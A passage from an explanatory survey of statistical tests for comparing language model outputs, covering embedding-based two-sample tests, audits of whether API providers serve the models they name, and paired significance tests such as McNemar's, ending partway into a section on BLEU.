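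The control casts doubt on this result. GPT-3.5 paraphrased every text a second time at the same temperature, so the two sets of paraphrases should have differed only by chance. The energy test still rejected the null hypothesis in 15 of the 20 comparisons, whereas a valid test would reject it in about one.

The rejections probably occurred because something other than chance differed between the two sets, such as a change to the model between runs or a step in the processing. They can't be due to both sets paraphrasing the same originals. Two paraphrases of one review resemble each other more than two random reviews do, which should push p-values towards 1. Consistent with this, four of the five comparisons that did not reject have p-values above 0.85.

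Park and colleagues conclude that the standard tests reject too easily, and propose their own. Their test clusters the human texts and, separately, one set of paraphrases, then applies both groupings to the other set of paraphrases. It tests whether the texts in that other set are equally close to the centres of their groups under the two groupings. With four choices for the number of clusters, there were 80 comparisons of human and machine text, and 77 were significant. But 24 of the 80 comparisons between the two sets of paraphrases were also significant, six times as many as expected by chance at the 5% level. The gap between 77 and 24 is decent evidence that GPT-3.5's paraphrases differ from human text, but the individual p-values are not reliable.

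### Nearest neighbours

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses nearest neighbours instead of average distances. It takes one sample, for example the human texts, as the reference, pools the embeddings of both samples, and counts the reference texts whose nearest neighbour is also a reference text. With 250 texts in each sample and no real difference between the samples, the expected count is 250 × 249/499, or about 125. A much higher count means the reference texts cluster together, apart from the others. A more general version counts several neighbours for each text.

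An older test by Norbert Henze counts such matches in both samples. In simulations where the samples had the same mean but the second was more spread out, Henze's test lost almost all its power, while ASK-NN had the most of the five methods compared. The likely reason is that in many dimensions, points from both samples have their nearest neighbours in the tighter one. In the extreme case, all 250 points in the tighter sample match and none in the wider sample do. The total of 250 is almost equal to the 249.5 expected by chance in Henze's test, whereas ASK-NN compares 250 with 125.

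This advantage depends on using the tighter sample as the reference, as those simulations always did. If the wider sample were the reference, the count would fall towards zero, but the test as Zakharov and colleagues define it rejects only when the count is high. A researcher who used human text as the reference could therefore fail to detect that a model's writing is less varied. ASK-NN also did worse than tests based on means or kernels when the samples differed in their means.

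Zakharov and colleagues compared research abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. Most of the tests, including ASK-NN, rarely missed the difference once the samples were of moderate size. However, when they calculated ASK-NN's p-values from a normal approximation, the false positive rate could differ from 5%. Calculating the p-values by shuffling the labels kept the rate close to 5% and the power high, so the shuffled version is preferable.

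### What an embedding can hide

A test on embeddings can detect only the differences that the embeddings preserve. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) altered texts and found that changes to syntax or coherence affected MAUVE's clusters, while several surface-level changes did not. The paper credits the clusters with most of MAUVE's success in matching human judgements of quality, and conjectures that ignoring surface detail helps when ranking strong models. But this insensitivity is a weakness in a test of whether two sets of texts come from the same distribution, because the test could miss an obvious surface quirk in a model's output. Other embeddings may preserve more than MAUVE's clusters do. A researcher can check by altering some human texts and seeing whether the test detects the change.

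A significant result can also be hard to interpret. In an example from Park and colleagues, a reviewer's description of a hotel as "not bad for a short stay" became "exceeded my expectations" in the highest-temperature paraphrase. The paraphrase changed both the opinion and the wording, and a small p-value on the embeddings would not show which change the test had detected. Meister and Cotterell's tests are narrower, but a large distance on length or stopwords at least shows which property differs.

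## Whether an API serves the model it names

Most people use large language models through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes a prompt from a program and returns the model's text. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and their customers see only the returned text. A provider can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to detect such changes. It compares a sample of the API's output with a sample from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same API at an earlier date.

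### The null hypothesis

The tester first chooses a set of prompts and a distribution π over them, usually giving every prompt the same chance. Each observation is a pair, consisting of a prompt x drawn from π and a completion y. The trusted model produces y in response to x with probability P(y | x), and the API does so with probability Q(y | x). The null hypothesis is that the joint distributions of prompts and completions are the same:

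H₀: π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every x and y

This is usually shortened to P = Q. Because π is the same on both sides, the hypothesis is only about how the two respond to the chosen prompts.

There are too many possible completions to estimate the probability of each one. With 25 prompts, completions of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are more than 10²⁵⁶ possible pairs of prompt and completion. The test therefore needs a statistic that summarises them.

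### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two observations are. Writing z and z′ for two independent observations, the MMD is:

MMD = E[k(z, z′), both from P] + E[k(z, z′), both from Q] − 2 E[k(z, z′), one from each]

E is the average over all such pairs. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD works like the energy distance between embeddings, but uses similarities instead of distances. The kernel is zero for completions of different prompts, so only pairs of completions of the same prompt affect the result.

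With N observations from each source, the estimate is:

MMD (estimated) = (sum within P's sample + sum within Q's sample) / (N(N − 1)) − 2 × (sum between the samples) / N²

The sums within each sample leave out the comparison of an observation with itself. This makes the estimate average zero when the null hypothesis is true, so individual estimates can be negative. The tester can compute the p-value with a permutation test. If the trusted model takes little compute to run, the tester can instead draw both samples from it many times and see how large the MMD gets by chance.

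### Three kernels

Gao and colleagues mainly compare three kernels. The one-hot kernel is 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts how often each string occurs in each completion, multiplies the two counts for each string and adds up the products. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which the two completions have the same token.

Suppose the trusted model answers a prompt with ABC and ABD, and the API answers it with XBC and XYC, where each letter is a token.

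| Pair | One-hot | All-substrings | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABD (both trusted) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| XBC, XYC (both API) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ABC, XBC | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| ABC, XYC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ABD, XBC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ABD, XYC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated MMD | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

With the Hamming kernel, completions from the same sample have a similarity of 2 and completions from different samples have an average similarity of 1, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. The one-hot kernel gives an MMD of 0 because no completion occurs twice. The other two ways of splitting these four completions into pairs both give a Hamming MMD of −1, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 1/3, the lowest possible with two completions per sample.

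The one-hot and all-substrings kernels are better in theory because their MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data they can detect any difference. But the one-hot kernel only counts exact matches, and two long completions hardly ever match exactly. The all-substrings kernel is slow to compute.

The Hamming MMD depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. If one model writes AA or BB, each half the time, and another writes AB or BA, each half the time, the MMD is zero even though the models never produce the same text. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because quantization and similar changes usually shift the frequencies at individual positions.

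### What the test can detect

In the simulations, the models continued 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages for 50 tokens each. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, or 250 from each source, and a significance level of 0.05, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets the provider recognise its own text.) For Llama-3 8B on the same task, the one-hot kernel's power was about 5%, no better than rejecting at random.

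The median hides a lot of variation between models.

| Model | Power: watermark | Power: 4-bit | Power: 8-bit | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test was weak at detecting fp16, which stores each parameter in 16 bits instead of the full 32. Its power grew slowly with more data, although some of the other tests eventually reached full power. The Hamming kernel apparently captures the differences between the two precisions poorly.

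Larger changes were easy to detect. The test almost always detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5. It detected every swap between models from different families, even when it compared characters instead of tokens, which lowers its power. It also had more than 50% power to detect 42 steps of additional training, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

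### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider), covering nine providers and four Llama models. They used up to three tasks: Wikipedia passages, programming problems from HumanEval and chat prompts from UltraChat. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks.

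Providers commonly run models at 16 bits, and the audit was not meant to penalise them for it. The null hypothesis was therefore composite, meaning that it could be true in more than one way, since the API could match either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. The audit compared the API with each version separately and rejected the null hypothesis only if both p-values were below 0.01. If the API serves the 16-bit version, the comparison with that version rejects at most 1% of the time, so the audit as a whole also rejects at most 1% of the time.

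The audit repeated the test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected. This gives some protection when the basic test is unreliable. On HumanEval, for example, 10% of single tests rejected the genuine 32-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B at a nominal significance level of 1%, but this is still far below the half needed to flag an endpoint.

The cost of this caution is power. With the results from the tasks combined, the 8-bit versions of the two 8B models failed only 0% and 12% of the tests, so an endpoint serving either would almost certainly pass. Together, one of only two providers to disclose changes of this kind, said that it used quantization, and all four of its endpoints passed. (Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together, as the paper discloses.)

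The exact figure of 11 also depends on the cutoff. Groq's Llama-3.1 70B endpoint failed 59% of the tests and Amazon's Llama-3 70B failed 58%, while Replicate's Llama-3 70B failed 48% and was therefore counted as passing. The Amazon figure is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which gives a rejection rate of 32% on Wikipedia, the only task listed for the 70B models. The Perplexity results are much clearer, since every test rejected on every task. Three sample continuations of one passage from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B all began by naming the same publisher and year, while those from the 32-bit model varied.

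Auditing the most expensive endpoint cost $0.14 on Wikipedia, $0.83 on HumanEval and $0.93 on UltraChat. All three tests together cost less than $0.02 for the cheapest endpoint.

### Different is not the same as worse

The MMD can show that an endpoint differs from the original, but not whether it is worse. Across pairs of endpoints and model versions, the Hamming MMD and the absolute gap in HumanEval accuracy had an R² of 0.392, so the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the size of the gap.

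The results for Llama-3.1 8B on HumanEval show how far the two questions can come apart.

| Version | Share of tests that rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 10% | 0.67 |
| 16-bit | 2% | 0.39 |
| Azure | 29% | 0.72 |
| Together | 27% | 0.66 |
| Fireworks | 100% | 0.68 |
| Amazon | 100% | 0.52 |
| Groq | 98% | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 100% | 0.06 |

Fireworks' endpoint failed every test but was as accurate as the 32-bit model. The 16-bit version, which counts as faithful under the null hypothesis, was far less accurate. The MMD can also be large when two versions are equally bad. Perplexity's endpoint wrote incorrect code and the 4-bit version wrote nonsense, so their outputs were very different although both were less than 10% accurate.

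Gao and colleagues recommend inspecting the outputs by hand when the MMD is large. This is sensible for tasks such as open-ended writing, where no program can check the answers. When answers can be checked, it is better to test accuracy directly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) does this for models that have been compressed or otherwise optimized, using only the questions that exactly one of the two models, original or optimized, answers correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. Suppose there are 20 such questions and the original is right on 15. The probability of 15 or more heads in 20 fair coin tosses is 0.021, so the optimized model is significantly worse at the 0.05 level. The test is not designed to detect changes that leave accuracy the same, which is what a customer worried about quality would want.

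### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

A test that costs a dollar is cheap to run once but expensive to run every hour on hundreds of endpoints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce the cost by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its likeliest next tokens. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and repeat this several times. The test statistic is the average gap between the two sets of responses:

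S = average over tokens of |mean log probability in sample 1 − mean log probability in sample 2|

If two tokens have mean log probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2 in the first sample and −0.6 and −1.0 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. A permutation test gives the p-value. A significance test is needed because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes each request together with a different set of others.

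To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five models. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, against 0.670 for the Hamming MMD. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly tests would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with the Hamming MMD. However, log-probability tracking requires an endpoint that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, did so.

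Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. They required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An ordinary significance test at the 0.05 level, run every hour on all 189 endpoints, would produce about 227 false positives a day even if nothing changed. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. At least one was probably trivial. On an endpoint from the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

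*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input tiny numerical fluctuations make it alternate between the two. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears. To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer.

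The simplest test rejects if a token appears in one sample and not in the other. This would be unreliable with only three new responses, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three responses will be the same a quarter of the time and the other token will be missing by chance. The method therefore compares three new responses to each of five prompts with 50 stored ones, and averages the total variation distance across the prompts. With hourly tests, it reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text, a temperature-zero version of the Hamming test, cost $67 and reached 0.88.

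About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, which occurred on 29 January when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. That confirmation makes this result more convincing than the 37 suspected changes, although it covers only one case.

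Comparing linguistic features is a more expensive alternative, but the results are easier to interpret. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests to features such as length, sentiment and perplexity under the older model GPT-2. The method needs only the text the API returns. For perplexity, samples of 11,000 texts from the same model had KS distances of 0.008 to 0.015, none of them significant. Samples of 22,000 texts from different models had distances of 0.183 to 0.516.

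The study also mixed the outputs of two models, as might happen if a provider switched models while a tester was collecting text. The perplexity test detected shifts of four or five percentage points in the mixture but missed two shifts of one point. The distances for the missed shifts were only 0.003 and 0.004, while independent samples of this size from one source would typically be about 0.008 apart. The mixtures therefore probably shared most of their texts, so the experiment is a poor guide to how small a shift the test could detect in fresh samples.

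### The same model with a different system prompt

Many providers add a system prompt, a hidden instruction that precedes the user's message. This changes the output distribution without changing the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with three harmless system prompts each, comparing their outputs with and without the prompt. The Hamming test rejected the hypothesis that the two output distributions were the same in 10 of the 15 cases. For three of the models, a single space as the system prompt was enough to cause a rejection.

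Wang and colleagues call these rejections false positives, which is right if the null hypothesis is that the provider runs the named model. But the Hamming test's null hypothesis is that the outputs have the same distribution, and the system prompt may well have changed that distribution. Detecting a hidden system prompt would be useful to a researcher who needs reproducible outputs, but a customer who suspects fraud needs a test that ignores it.

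AgentProv is meant for the second purpose. It tests agents, models that act by calling software tools, by comparing which tool they choose when several, such as three calendar programs, would do the job equally well. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two sets of choice frequencies, which is the MMD with a one-hot kernel. That kernel failed on long completions because they almost never repeat, but here each question has only about four to six possible outcomes. A permutation test shuffles the responses within each question. A full audit takes 1,000 requests (20 questions, 50 times each) and costs less than $1.

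AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and rejected in only one of the 15 system-prompt cases. It accepted seven of nine commercial endpoints, while the Hamming test accepted one. Only the providers know which models those endpoints were running, so we can't tell which test was right. A provider could evade AgentProv by mixing models. The test did not reject when half of the requests for GPT-4o went to GPT-4o and the other half to GPT-4o-mini.

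*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler questions, such as asking a model to pick a number, letter or colour. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so these frequencies serve as a fingerprint. The method tests each question separately and combines the p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. Once the tester has stored the trusted model's answers, an audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The method had high detection rates across 240 pairings of a named model with a substitute, but it could still reject the correct model if its settings had changed.

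Another solution is to include more of the settings an honest provider might use in the composite null hypothesis. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, includes 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. The tester needs the named model's weights to measure how surprising each API response is under that model.

1. Choose the temperature at which the responses as a whole are about as surprising as expected, which absorbs most of the effect of honest settings.
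2. Count the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
3. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold high enough to keep false alarms at 5% or less under every configuration on the list.

With 200 requests, false alarm rates were at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, but zero in one other. A broad null hypothesis protects honest providers, but a test not designed for it may detect almost nothing. An adapted version of the Hamming test, calibrated on the same configurations, had no power against 10% substitution in the main comparison.

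### Changing the prompt on purpose

The same kind of test can check whether changing a prompt affects a model's answers. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, and convert each answer to an embedding. They calculate the similarities between pairs of answers to the original prompt, and between answers to the original and altered prompts. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the distributions of these two sets of similarities are.

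The permutation test shuffles the answers and recalculates the similarities each time. Shuffling the similarities directly would be invalid, because similarities that share an answer are not independent. Like other tests on embeddings, this one can miss changes in wording.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to make no difference and four others, including a comedian and a child, to change the answers. The results for GPT-4 roughly fitted this pattern, since none of the medical roles had a significant effect and two of the other four did. For Gemma-2-9B, three of the medical roles had a significant effect and none of the others did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust.

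That conclusion is shaky because Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, fitted the expected pattern better than GPT-4. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on its answers, while three of the other roles did. Effects of nearly the same size also differed in significance. For GPT-4, the conference reviewer role had an effect size of 0.28 (p < 0.01), while the child role had an effect size of 0.27, which was not significant. Across the nine models and eight roles, 18 of the 72 tests were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with about four expected by chance, so some roles almost certainly change the answers. But all 72 tests used the same healthcare scenario, so they can't show how robust any of the models is in general.

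## Two systems on the same test items: the tests in the 2018 guide

*The Hitchhiker's Guide*, by Dror and colleagues, is the field's standard reference on comparing two systems' scores on the same test set. It covers six main tests, all of which can compare the systems item by item.

### Six paired tests

| Test | Null hypothesis | What it uses from each item | Main assumption | A suitable measure |
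|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The mean difference is zero | Size of the difference | The mean difference is roughly normal | Share of words parsed correctly in a sentence |
| Sign test | Each system is equally likely to do better on a new item | Which system did better | No ties | A judge's preference between two outputs |
| McNemar's test | Both systems are equally likely to be right | Whether exactly one system was right | Scores are right or wrong | Accuracy at labelling reviews positive or negative |
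| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric around zero | Direction of the difference and its rank by size | Differences can be ranked | Perplexity |
| Permutation test | The systems' outputs on each item are interchangeable | The scores themselves | None beyond the null hypothesis | F-score |
| Paired bootstrap | The new system is no better | The scores themselves | The test set represents the population well | ROUGE, a score for summaries |

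All six also assume that the items are independent.

An example shows how much the third column matters. Suppose two parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences) analyse the same eight sentences. Parser A does better on six, by 12, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 4 percentage points, and worse on the other two, by 1 and 2 points.

- The sign test uses only the count of six wins in eight. Six or more heads in eight fair coin tosses have a probability of 37/256, so the two-sided p-value is 0.29.
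- The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences from 1 (smallest) to 8 (largest). Parser B's two wins have ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Of the 256 ways to assign a winner to each sentence, only 5 give B a total of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256, or 0.039.
- The permutation test uses the differences themselves. Only 4 of the 256 patterns favour A by at least as much as the real one, so the two-sided p-value is 8/256, or 0.031.
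- The t-test divides the mean difference, 5.25 points, by its standard error, 1.71 points. The result is 3.07, which gives a p-value of 0.018.

The sign test has the least power here because it ignores that A's wins are large and B's are tiny. The t-test gives the smallest p-value, but it assumes a normal distribution, which eight sentences are too few to confirm.

### One data set, several p-values

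When two systems answer the same set of questions, such as 1,000 questions, and each answer is scored as right or wrong, the paired tests use nearly the same information, but their p-values can still fall on different sides of 0.05.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| A wrong | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

System A's accuracy is 76% and B's is 74%. These are the two-sided p-values.

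| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | 0.30 |
| Paired t-test | 0.045 |
| McNemar's test, no correction | 0.046 |
| McNemar's test, mid-p version | 0.046 |
| Paired bootstrap | About 0.05 |
| McNemar's test, continuity correction | 0.057 |
| McNemar's test, exact version | 0.057 |

The exact sign test (leaving out ties) and a permutation test that tries every possible swap also give 0.057, because with right-or-wrong scores they are the same calculation as the exact McNemar test. The Wilcoxon test provides no extra information either, because all the non-zero differences are the same size.

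### Why the unpaired test gives 0.30

The unpaired z-test treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives its standard error as:

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the average of the two error rates, 0.25, and n is 1,000. The standard error is 1.94 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points is only 1.03 standard errors.

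If the systems' errors were really independent, the two would disagree about 375 times in 1,000. They disagree only 100 times, because mostly the same questions are hard for both. Dietterich's corrected standard error uses the number of disagreements, with b for the questions only A gets right and c for those only B gets right:

SE = √(b + c)/n = √100/1,000 = 1 percentage point

The gap is now 2 standard errors, and the p-value falls to 0.046.

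Ignoring the pairing usually makes a difference look less significant than it is, as *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) found in a set of NLP experiments. But it can also produce too many false positives when the two systems disagree more often than independent ones would. In some of Dietterich's simulations, the unpaired test did this for two algorithms with equal overall accuracy, each of which was weak on the half of the data where the other was strong.

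Pairing can make a test on real language models much more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* compares Llama-3.1 8B with a version that stores some of its intermediate results at lower precision. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. Only the original was right on 1,241 questions, and only the lower-precision version was right on 1,042. A paired test on these counts gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00002, while an unpaired test on the same accuracies would give about 0.04.

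The two accuracies alone therefore do not determine the p-value. Two systems with accuracies of 76% and 74% on 1,000 questions could disagree on as few as 20 questions or as many as 500, and the p-value could be anywhere from 0.000002 to 0.37. Readers need the score on each item to run the test, so they can rarely run it from published results, as Gorman and Bedrick (2019) point out in *We need to talk about standard splits*.

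### Why the versions of McNemar's test disagree

McNemar's test is the coin-toss comparison described earlier for compressed models, applied here to the 100 questions on which the systems disagree. The usual statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 40)²/100 = 4

The chi-square distribution gives a p-value of 0.046 for this 60–40 split. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least that uneven, which gives 0.057.

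The gap arises because the number of heads is a whole number and the chi-square curve is smooth. The cutoff on the curve falls in the middle of the outcome "exactly 60", so the chi-square test counts only about half of that outcome's probability, whereas the exact test counts all of it. The continuity correction approximates the exact test by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 19²/100 = 3.61 and a p-value of 0.057. The mid-p version uses the exact probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed split.

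With 100 disagreements, no version of the test can have a false positive rate of exactly 5%. Rejecting from 60–40 upwards gives a rate of 5.7%, and rejecting from 61–39 upwards gives 3.5%. The exact test always uses the stricter threshold, which reduces its power. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, measured the effect of this strictness by calculating false positive rates at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs.

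| Version | Average rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |
| Continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% | None |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | None |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | None |

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against ever reporting the exact or continuity-corrected one. Their advice is reasonable, although of the four tests, only the exact test is guaranteed to keep the false positive rate at or below the significance level.

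Researchers have not settled on one version. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses no correction, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, uses the exact test. For the 1,000 questions above, the difference would be significant without the correction, but not with the continuity correction or the exact test.

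The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test matters even more. Dror and colleagues use a one-sided null hypothesis, and the one-sided exact p-value here is 0.028. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher chose the direction in advance. A researcher who chooses the test after seeing the results can get either a significant or a non-significant result from the same 60–40 split.

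### The decision tree

Dror and colleagues reduce the choice of test to two questions.

1. Does the test statistic come from a known distribution? If so, use a parametric test such as the t-test.
2. If not, is the data set small? If so, use the bootstrap or a permutation test. If it is large, use a test that needs no resampling, such as the sign test or the Wilcoxon test.

For the first question, they suggest checking normality with a test such as Shapiro–Wilk, and note that averages over many items tend towards a normal distribution. Some common measures are not averages. In *Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks*, an appendix to the guide, Dror and Reichart (2018) allow the t-test for recall, the share of the correct answers that a system finds, because the answer key fixes its denominator. They recommend the bootstrap or a permutation test for precision, the share of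 the system's own answers that are correct, because its denominator changes with the system. They recommend the same two tests for the F-score, which combines precision and recall, and for BLEU, the usual score for machine translation.

At the tree's second question, Dror and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for small data sets, but in their survey of published papers they count a bootstrap on a small test set as a misuse. By "small" they seem to mean a data set that a computer can resample in a reasonable time in the tree, and one that may not represent the population in the survey. They don't give a number for either meaning.

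The permutation test resolves most of this. It doesn't need the sample to stand in for the population, and with eight sentences a computer can check all 256 patterns. The bootstrap is unreliable at that size, as it was with the six sentence lengths earlier. The tree's advice for large data sets is also less useful than it looks. A computer can shuffle the scores of several thousand items 10,000 times in seconds, so there is seldom a good reason to ignore the size of the differences to save that time.

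The guide and its appendix are also inconsistent about accuracy. The survey treats a t-test on right-or-wrong answers as incorrect, even when the measure is an average, but Dror and Reichart list the t-test as valid for accuracy and for exact match in question answering. The choice hardly matters in the example above, where the t-test gives 0.045 and McNemar's test gives 0.046. It could matter when the two systems disagree on only a few test items, because the normal approximation is then poor.

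### What papers did in 2017

Dror and colleagues surveyed the long papers from the 2017 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the papers in the 2017 volume of its journal, TACL.

| | ACL | TACL |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental papers | 180 | 33 |
| Tested significance | 63 | 18 |
| Tested, but did not name the test | 21 | 3 |
| Named a test that did not suit the data | 6 | 0 |
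| Needed to allow for several data sets | 110 | 19 |
| Did so | 3 | 4 |

Only 36 of the 180 conference papers (20%) named a test that met the survey's criteria. The t-test was the most common choice, with 17 papers using it. The count of six unsuitable tests is based on the survey's strict rule about t-tests and could be lower under the appendix's rule. The much larger problem is that 117 papers had no test. Hardly any of the papers with several data sets corrected for multiple comparisons, although each extra test adds a chance of a false positive.

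A later review gives little sign of improvement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a paper presenting a benchmark depends less on showing that one particular system wins. Still, other researchers follow benchmark papers in how they report their scores.

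### Dependent test items

Dror and colleagues left one serious problem open, the dependence between test items such as sentences from the same article. They considered its effect hard to quantify and asked statisticians for help. Eighteen years earlier, Yeh had named the same problem as a topic to study next.

A paired test accounts for the dependence between two systems' scores on the same item, but not for dependence between items. *MameLoshnLM*, for instance, applies the exact McNemar test to individual words to compare how well models find the words' dictionary forms. The test is exact only if the words are independent, and a model that gets one word in a sentence wrong may well get neighbouring words wrong too.

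Gorman and Bedrick showed that a significant difference between two systems may not hold up when the same data are divided differently into training and test sets. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and compared them word by word with the mid-p McNemar test. On the standard division of the Wall Street Journal data, the Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS, with 97.35% accuracy against 97.22%. They then divided the sentences at random 20 times. The Stanford tagger was significantly better in only one of these divisions, and it was worse in two.

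They conclude that the original result was overfitted to the standard test set. Part of the drop comes from their stricter threshold, which corrects for running 20 tests. Dependence may also have contributed. The standard test set consists of whole sections of the newspaper, and a few articles that happen to suit one tagger can contain thousands of words.

Random division puts sentences from one article into both the training and test sets. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argue in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random division makes systems look better than they would on new text. Even deliberately difficult divisions, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, often underestimated the errors on new samples.

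A researcher who knows which items belong together can measure the effect of dependence. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, did this for speech recognition by resampling whole blocks of utterances, such as everything one speaker says in a meeting, instead of single utterances. In one simulation, they divided 3,000 utterances into blocks of 30, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each block. The ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference in 69.2% of runs, compared with 94.9% for the block version.

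That simulation somewhat overstates the effect, because it generated the two systems' errors independently. Real systems tend to make more errors on the same speakers, and some of that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between them. But the effect was also large when Liu and Peng compared two of their own recognisers on real recordings of meetings. Resampling blocks raised the standard error of the difference from 0.067 to 0.153 percentage points, though the improvement of 1.80 points remained significant.

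The method needs a reasonable number of blocks, and items in different blocks must be close to independent. Clustered standard errors make a similar adjustment with a formula. Without such an adjustment, a p-value near the threshold means little. If dependence doubled the standard error in the 1,000-question example, the p-value would rise from 0.046 to 0.32, a far bigger change than switching between versions of McNemar's test could make.

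## Machine translation scores and resampling tests

The paired t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test all need a separate score for each test item. BLEU, for many years the standard score in machine translation, does not break down in this way. It measures how many of the word sequences in a system's output also occur in a human reference translation, and it pools the counts from the whole test set:

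BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that match the reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score if the output as a whole is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

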